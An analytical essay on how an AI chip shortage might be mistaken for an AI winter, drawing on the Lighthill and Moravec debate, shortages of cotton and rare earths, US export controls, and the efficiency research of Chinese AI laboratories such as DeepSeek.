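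Lighthill had argued the opposite three years earlier, that the combinatorial explosion would use up any gain in speed. Both arguments can be correct, because they apply to different methods. In the kind of search Lighthill had in mind, a computer faster by Moravec's factor of a million could handle only about twenty more facts. But the work of training a neural network grows roughly with its size multiplied by the number of examples, so the same computer could train a network a thousand times larger on a thousand times as many examples.

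Lighthill was right about the searches he described, but his argument gave no reason to dismiss methods whose computation grows more slowly with problem size. Moravec was right that hardware held some ideas back, but expert systems gained little from the faster machines of the late 1980s.

The hardware lottery is an awkward argument for a sponsor, because supporters of any failed idea can say that it needs a bigger computer. A sponsor in 1973 could not have known that neural networks would succeed if given forty years and that most general-purpose search programs would not. But a sponsor can ask how much a method's results improve with each increase in compute. Steady improvement is a good reason to provide more, while a method that barely improves with ten times the compute probably has some other problem.

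### How a long shortage could pass for a technical limit

If chips became so scarce that developers could not train larger models for two or three years, new models would still improve as researchers found better methods, but more slowly than customers expected. Developers might also ration their best models, move customers to smaller ones or raise prices. Customers would notice the slower progress and worse service, but could not easily tell that a chip shortage was the cause.

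Investors would have the same difficulty. AI companies say little about how much compute each model used, so an outsider who sees scores level off cannot tell whether the developer lacked chips or the method had reached its limit. Some investors would assume the latter and withdraw. Their misreading of the shortage would then cause a real fall in demand for chips and in rental prices, which would seem to prove that the doubters had been right from the start.

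The opposite mistake, blaming a shortage for a slowdown that has another cause, is just as easy to make. A developer whose models had stopped improving would have a strong incentive to blame the chip shortage, much as some participants in Strategic Computing blamed budget cuts for its poor results.

Published results at several levels of compute would guard against both mistakes. Suppose a developer's models make 10 per cent errors at one level, 8 per cent with ten times the compute and 6.4 per cent with a hundred times. Each step removes a fifth of the errors, so the next should give about 5.1 per cent, but the developer can't get the chips for it. The trend is then a reason to blame the shortage for the pause, and the prediction can be checked when the chips arrive. If errors had instead gone from 10 to 8 to 7.9 per cent, the method would have nearly stopped improving before the shortage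 began. Such trends can break, and fewer errors on a test may be worth little to a customer, so they cannot replace evidence of what people will pay.

Forecasters could protect themselves similarly by stating how much compute they expect developers to have. If a shortage intervenes, a forecast like "Machines will do this by 2029" fails, and the miss looks like a failure of AI. The forecast would still be a fair test after the delay if it said "Machines will do this within a year of developers having ten times today's compute." Forecasts in the 1960s rarely included such conditions, so critics could easily count every missed date against the technology.

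The most useful market records would be chip rental prices together with hours used, and orders backed by deposits, since a customer who has paid a deposit is less likely to be ordering the same chips twice. It would also help to compare developers who have plenty of chips with similar ones who do not, such as Chinese laboratories under export controls.

### Which of Senator's endings fits a shortage

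Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, investment stops, and researchers avoid the term AI when they apply for grants. Senator puts expert systems in this group. In "realism", the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology can and cannot do, and the technology becomes part of larger systems. In "explosion", the boom turns out to be justified and the technology transforms the world. Senator's example is the internet, which did so only after the hype of the late 1990s and some later growing pains.

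All three outcomes depend on how the technology compares with what people expected of it. A shortage delays that comparison, so a shortage alone is not a sign of any one of them. It would delay an AI explosion if one were coming, and it might also delay disillusionment by giving developers a temporary excuse.

A moderate shortage could still push buyers towards something like realism. In the illustrative market, the 40 units worth least to their buyers, out of the original 100, drop out when the price rises to 140. Companies facing such prices would have to work out which of their uses of AI are worth paying for, and drop experiments of little value. They would learn about costs this way, but Senator's realism also requires them to understand the technology's limits, which they would not learn from high prices.

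Disillusionment is the most likely bad ending, because a shortage can cause it even if the technology works. The most exposed companies are "neoclouds", which rent out GPUs and have often borrowed heavily to buy them. Shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell 11 per cent on one day in late November as worries spread about a glut of chips. If companies borrow and build to meet exaggerated orders, they could go bankrupt when the shortage ends and compute becomes plentiful. Lenders would then have good reason to stop financing data centres, but researchers would have cheaper computing. Researchers had no similar benefit in the winter of the late 1980s, because cheap workstations arrived when few companies still wanted to run expert systems on them.

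## Natural experiments: what input shortages did to innovation and research

A cotton shortage in the 1860s and a rare-earth shortage after 2010 both led inventors to look for ways to use less of the scarce material or replace it. Chinese AI laboratories have had limited access to the best chips since October 2022, and some have changed their research in similar ways. In all three cases buyers still wanted the finished product, so these are closer precedents for a supply-driven pause than the AI winters are.

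### British cotton machinery during the American Civil War

Britain could not grow cotton, and in 1860 it bought 77 per cent of its supply from the American South and 17 per cent from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports. Output of British cotton goods fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours.

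The mills turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to use. Its seeds were small and clung to the fibres, shippers packed it very tightly, and it contained more leaves and dirt. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) tested whether inventors responded to these problems. An earlier version (Hanlon, 2014) describes the method and results in detail.

Hanlon collected British patents for 1855 to 1876, which the Patent Office had sorted by type of machine. Three types dealt with the faults of Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibres; and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt. He compared these with 19 other types of machine for preparing and spinning fibres. The makers of those 19 types went through the same war and slump, but their machines did little to make Indian cotton easier to use.

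Before the war, the three types accounted for 4 to 6 per cent of patents in the whole group. Their share rose above 15 per cent during the war, peaking in 1863. After allowing for lasting differences between machine types, Hanlon found that patents on the three types roughly tripled relative to the others. Hanlon then repeated the calculation for all 1,540 ways of choosing three types out of the 22, and almost no other choice gave such a large increase.

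The extra patents were not all trivial. The number of patents whose owners paid to renew them after three years rose at least as much, although Hanlon's strictest statistical test cannot rule out chance for this smaller group. The machine maker Dobson & Barlow had made no cotton gins before the war, then used four designs in four years. Hanlon estimates that the mills wasted 22 per cent of the Indian cotton they used in 1862, but 15.5 to 17.9 per cent by 1866–68.

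Inventors could instead have looked for ways to use less American cotton. Whether they work on the scarce input or its replacement depends on how easily buyers can switch between the two, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 per cent change in the relative price of two inputs changes the ratio in which buyers use them by 2 per cent. In the model Hanlon uses, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, the value of a new machine design is proportional to

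p^(1/α) × Z

where Z is the amount of cotton of the kind the machine handles, p is the price of the cloth made from it, and α is raw cotton's share of the cost of cloth. Suppose α is one half and the supply of Indian cotton doubles. If customers readily accept the extra cloth, its price might fall by only 10 per cent, so a machine for Indian cotton becomes worth 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 times as much. If they don't, the price might fall by 40 per cent, and the machine is worth only 0.6² × 2 = 0.72 times as much.

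In the model, an elasticity above 1 draws inventors to the input that has become more plentiful. Above 2, their inventions eventually make that input more expensive relative to the scarce one than it was before the shortage. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at first, but began to recover in October 1862 and was back to its pre-war level in 1863, while Indian cotton was still unusually plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their suppliers were too small to attract much invention, and their relative prices stayed low. An earlier estimate put the elasticity between Indian and American cotton at 1.96. Hanlon's own estimates are higher but imprecise, so the evidence fits the model but doesn't test it closely.

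Eugene Brady argued in 1963 that the slump began with weak demand, because British mills had already made too much cloth. He pointed out that their stocks of raw cotton stayed high relative to imports. Hanlon replies that this ratio is misleading because imports and stocks both fell a great deal. Prices support Hanlon, since every kind of raw cotton became much more expensive. Hanlon leaves open the harder question of whether the inventions came from deliberate research or from experience with Indian cotton.

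Recorded forecasts of the cotton supply also changed. In August 1862 *The Economist* predicted that the southern states would produce less cotton at higher cost for some time, and perhaps for ever. Hanlon thinks such forecasts encouraged invention, because a new machine was a better investment if the shortage was going to last. In the late 1980s, by contrast, AI's sponsors lowered their expectations of the technology itself.

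### Rare earths and the 2007 export rule

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that go into magnets, batteries and catalysts, usually in small amounts. China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, and the prices of individual elements rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

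Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied how industries that use rare earths responded. They measured each industry's exposure by how much of five elements it used and how hard each element was to replace. They compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010, using data from 2002 to 2018. They used a language model to identify patents for inventions that used rare earths more efficiently or replaced them.

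Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation (a typical distance) above average had 7.4 per cent more of these patents after the restrictions began, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points faster a year. The South Korean firm Daesung Electric, for example, patented a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet and cited the recent price rise as a reason. Alfaro and colleagues found no clear increase in patents among exposed industries within China, where manufacturers could still get the metals.

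Unlike the cotton inventors, these firms worked mainly on reducing their need for the scarce input. This fits the theory, because Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour is well below 1 in many industries. When an input has no good replacement, ways to use less of it become more valuable as the input's price rises.

The shortage explains the surge in patents better than the growth of the electric car and wind turbine industries, which were also expanding quickly after 2010. Alfaro and colleagues controlled for subsidies, demand and each industry's total patents. They also point out that the surge disappeared after 2015, when China lifted the restrictions but green technology kept growing.

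The export result is easier to misread because it compares industries with one another. Exposed industries could have grown faster than others and still have done worse than they would have with cheap rare earths. In a simulation, Alfaro and colleagues found that new technology made up for almost all of other countries' losses. But they set the strength of innovation to match the patent data, so the simulation is not independent evidence.

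In 2007, the United States restricted sales to China of 59 types of product with possible military uses. It had planned to restrict 77, but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the other 18.

The affected firms' imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by about 90 per cent relative to the comparison group. Purchases from other countries did not make up for the loss. These firms increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted products.

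These figures suggest that a shortage can raise research budgets, whereas sponsors cut them in the AI winters. The comparison is imperfect because officials chose the 59 products mainly for their military value, so the two groups of firms may have had different prospects. The affected firms also patented much more on unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues interpret this as broad adaptation, but it could partly reflect government support. Patent counts also do not show whether the firms could match the products they had lost access to.

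Other studies also suggest that shortages can spur innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article on AI policy, cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. In *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Clancy describes suggestive evidence that the US economy turned away from oil after the price shocks of the 1970s. But chips are a much larger part of an AI laboratory's costs than rare earths are of a car's. Laboratories also need chips for training experiments, so a shortage may leave them without enough chips to look for ways around it.

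### What Chinese AI laboratories worked on

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) records that it tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024. To comply with the early rules, Nvidia developed the H800 for Chinese customers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

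This is a weaker natural experiment than the others. The controls applied to every laboratory in China, so no similar group kept its access to chips. American laboratories had the chips, but also far more money. The most detailed evidence comes from DeepSeek, which publishes technical reports and gets a lot of press but may not be typical.

DeepSeek has put much of its effort into architectures that need less computation. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning it is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. About 49 billion parameters, or 3 per cent of the total, are active at a time.

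V4 also needs less computation and memory for long texts. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. V4 compresses its stored information about earlier tokens into fewer entries, and some of its layers use only the most relevant ones. At a million tokens, V4 needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the memory for stored entries that DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 needed.

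A second line of research is low-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers with fewer bits. 1.6 trillion parameters take up 3.2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each, but would take up only 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits. However, a 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so rounding errors can make the model worse. DeepSeek used 4-bit numbers for V4's experts and exposed the model to the rounding late in training so it could adjust. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) proposes a 4-bit format for Huawei chips to use in the earlier and much larger stage of training.

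Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave more examples in testimony to a US House committee in April 2026. Alibaba had worked intensively on 4-bit versions of its Qwen models, and Moonshot AI had built a 4-bit model and a more efficient way to process long texts. Chan acknowledged that American laboratories were also developing low-precision methods, but thought efficiency was much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

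DeepSeek also tried to replace Nvidia's chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, a newsletter article that draws on Chinese reporting, attributes part of V4's delay to moving the training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 and ultimately trained V4 on Nvidia chips. But it wrote some of V4's low-level code in a language that programmers can adapt to different chips, and Huawei confirmed that its own systems could run the finished model.

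This work resembles the redesign of machinery for Indian cotton and is the best evidence of a change caused by the shortage. A laboratory that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have had little reason to spend months moving to weaker ones. Even here the cause was partly political. ChinaTalk thinks DeepSeek was under more pressure than other laboratories to prove that Chinese chips could do the job.

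The shortage is a poorer explanation for open weights, the practice of publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can run it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* suggests that the restrictions may have increased the value of models that people can run and adapt locally. Publishing a model also lets customers run it on their own chips, which helps a laboratory that has too few. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different motive in a 2024 interview, saying he wanted China to contribute to technology instead of relying on other countries' work. By the time DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, other Chinese laboratories were moving away from open weights, although chips were still scarce. ChinaTalk attributes the change to their need for revenue.

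### Whether ambitions or funding fell

DeepSeek delayed some of its plans without giving up its main goal. Liang said in the 2024 interview that the company was pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work, and had little interest in products. V4 still handles only text because DeepSeek lacked the compute and cash to train a model that could also generate images and other media. Five months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presented a cheaper model as a starting point for further scaling. DeepSeek was therefore trying to save compute to build more capable models.

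Outsiders' expectations moved more. After V3 and R1, people expected a great deal from V4, and Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) describes their disappointment. DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 about three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning tests, and ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger. People were disappointed with one company's model but still expected rapid progress from AI as a whole, whereas in the late 1980s buyers became disappointed with nearly every company selling expert systems.

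Customers still wanted DeepSeek's V4. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported its low prices at launch, but DeepSeek warned that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many requests the larger version could handle. The company expected to cut that version's price substantially once Huawei shipped more chips.

The evidence on funding is mixed. DeepSeek began looking for outside investors in April 2026 because it needed money for larger models and staff. At least one investor was eager, since Liang had already refused an offer from a large company that wanted a 20 per cent stake. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had sold shares to the public by then. But Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years averages about $18 billion a year, compared with Microsoft's roughly $80 billion in 2025. Chinese laboratories had less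 money, but these figures don't show that the chip controls were the reason.

DeepSeek also lost important researchers, but those who went to ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi joined companies that were also developing AI, so they stayed in the field. In the late 1980s, by contrast, AI had fewer openings for new researchers because research grants had become scarcer. Still, ChinaTalk attributes DeepSeek's losses partly to Liang's decision not to build a profitable business, a mistake that a laboratory with plenty of chips could also have made.

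### Other explanations for the Chinese results

It is unclear how severe the shortage was. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before restrictions took effect, smuggled others and rented computing power abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that fear of American scrutiny may have made owners of Chinese AI supercomputers more secretive. Its database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of China's estimated AI computing performance. If a laboratory had more chips than outsiders think, its efficient methods would explain less of its success.

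The controls also changed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* reports that licences later allowed some sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200, while members of Congress considered restricting access through foreign data centres. A study that compares only the years before and after October 2022 would miss these changes.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates another problem, because it lets a developer improve the weaker model without paying for all the research and training behind the stronger one. In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation helped but cannot explain all of their progress, because it has limits and their published research contains real innovations. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured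 how much each contributed. DeepSeek also uses distillation to combine several specialised models of its own into one, so a technical report that mentions the method is not evidence of copying.

The most important objection is that laboratories with plenty of chips also want to save compute. *HiFloat4* cites a 2025 paper on training language models in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* justifies the new architecture by the growing amount of computation needed for long texts and long chains of reasoning, a problem every developer faces. 4-bit numbers also help more on newer American chips than on the older Nvidia chips available to DeepSeek, which cannot calculate with them directly. On V4's hardware, 4-bit numbers saved memory but did not raise the maximum calculation speed.

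A better test would compare the share of research that Chinese and American laboratories devoted to efficiency before and after October 2022, allowing for their budgets. If the share rose much more in China, the controls would be a likely cause. None of these sources makes that comparison. The shortage probably made efficiency a higher priority in China, but the evidence is mostly examples and expert opinion. The cotton and rare-earth studies make the explanation more believable, since inventors in other industries reacted the same way.

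### How the shortages differed from the winters

The evidence for a difference between shortages and winters is stronger for research practice than for expectations.

| | AI winters | Input shortages | Evidence for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Buyers and sponsors expected less from the technology | In 1862 *The Economist* predicted a lasting fall in supply; DeepSeek kept its long-term goal | Mostly inferred: there are only a few statements and no repeated survey |
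| Institutions | DARPA cut AI spending and most start-ups disappeared | Firms affected by the 2007 rule spent more on research | Observed for those firms; inferred for AI laboratories |
| Research practice | Sponsors moved money towards work with measurable progress | Inventors tried to save or replace the missing input | Observed in patents; partly inferred for AI laboratories |

Some changes in research also lasted longer than others. Machines for Indian cotton had fallen back to 6 per cent of patents by 1867, two years after the war, and the surge in rare-earth patents ended when the restrictions did. The statistical methods and shared tests that spread through AI after 1987 remained for decades.

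People can keep using inventions after patenting falls. A mill could run an improved machine for years without anyone patenting another. Similarly, an AI laboratory could return to training larger models once chips became plentiful but keep its efficient architecture. A shortage may therefore leave researchers with useful methods that last, but change little about what they consider important. This is an inference from two other industries, because the Chinese laboratories have not yet had plentiful chips.

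### Catching up after an interruption

Some people expect AI to jump ahead after a pause in training new models, because developers could immediately use much more compute if chips had kept improving. This possible jump is known as "hardware overhang". In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for earlier cases in which an outside event interrupted a technology while its main input kept improving.

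Heninger examined several hundred graphs of costs, production and performance from two collections, and found no good example of progress pausing and then quickly returning to its earlier trend. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and only small gains followed until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once record-breakers began to use them, speeds rose very quickly for two years. The record still did not quite return to its earlier trend, and another pause followed.

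Optical cables returned to their earlier trend after a pause, but the pause was technical, because the next generation of cable needed three improvements at once. Progress resumed when engineers had all three. Alcohol production in the United States after Prohibition might have been a useful case, since other industries had improved during the ban, but Heninger could not find comparable costs from before and after the ban.

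The search is useful but cannot show that catching up is rare. Heninger does not report how many of the graphs included an interruption with an outside cause. If only a few did, one near-example would not be a low rate. Many of the technologies also had no clear trend to return to.

Heninger suggests several reasons why progress might not catch up. Governments seldom remove a ban completely. Investors may lose interest during a pause, and skilled people who leave for other fields take longer to return. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, so chip makers would have less reason to improve them.

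These reasons apply differently to a shortage. When factories cannot make enough chips, strong demand gives them a reason to expand, and no government has to lift a ban. British cotton imports and production recovered almost immediately after the Civil War, but returning to earlier volumes is easier than catching up with a rising trend. Investors and staff could still leave if they mistook the shortage for a technical failure.

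A shortage, on the other hand, would leave developers with no unused chips, so their advantage when it ended would come mainly from methods they had developed during it. If a laboratory halved the compute it needed for a given result and then doubled its supply of chips, it could do four times as much as before. Whether this would bring it back to the old trend depends on how fast its efficiency and chip supply had been growing before the shortage.

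The revival of neural networks on graphics chips made for other purposes somewhat resembles the jet-powered land speed records, but it does not meet Heninger's conditions, because neural networks had earlier been neglected mainly for technical reasons. Large sales of H200 chips to China could provide a closer test. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million of them in one year would supply more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028. If that many were delivered, researchers could compare how quickly Chinese models improved before and afterwards, though they would have to account for the chips that laboratories had already been renting or smuggling.
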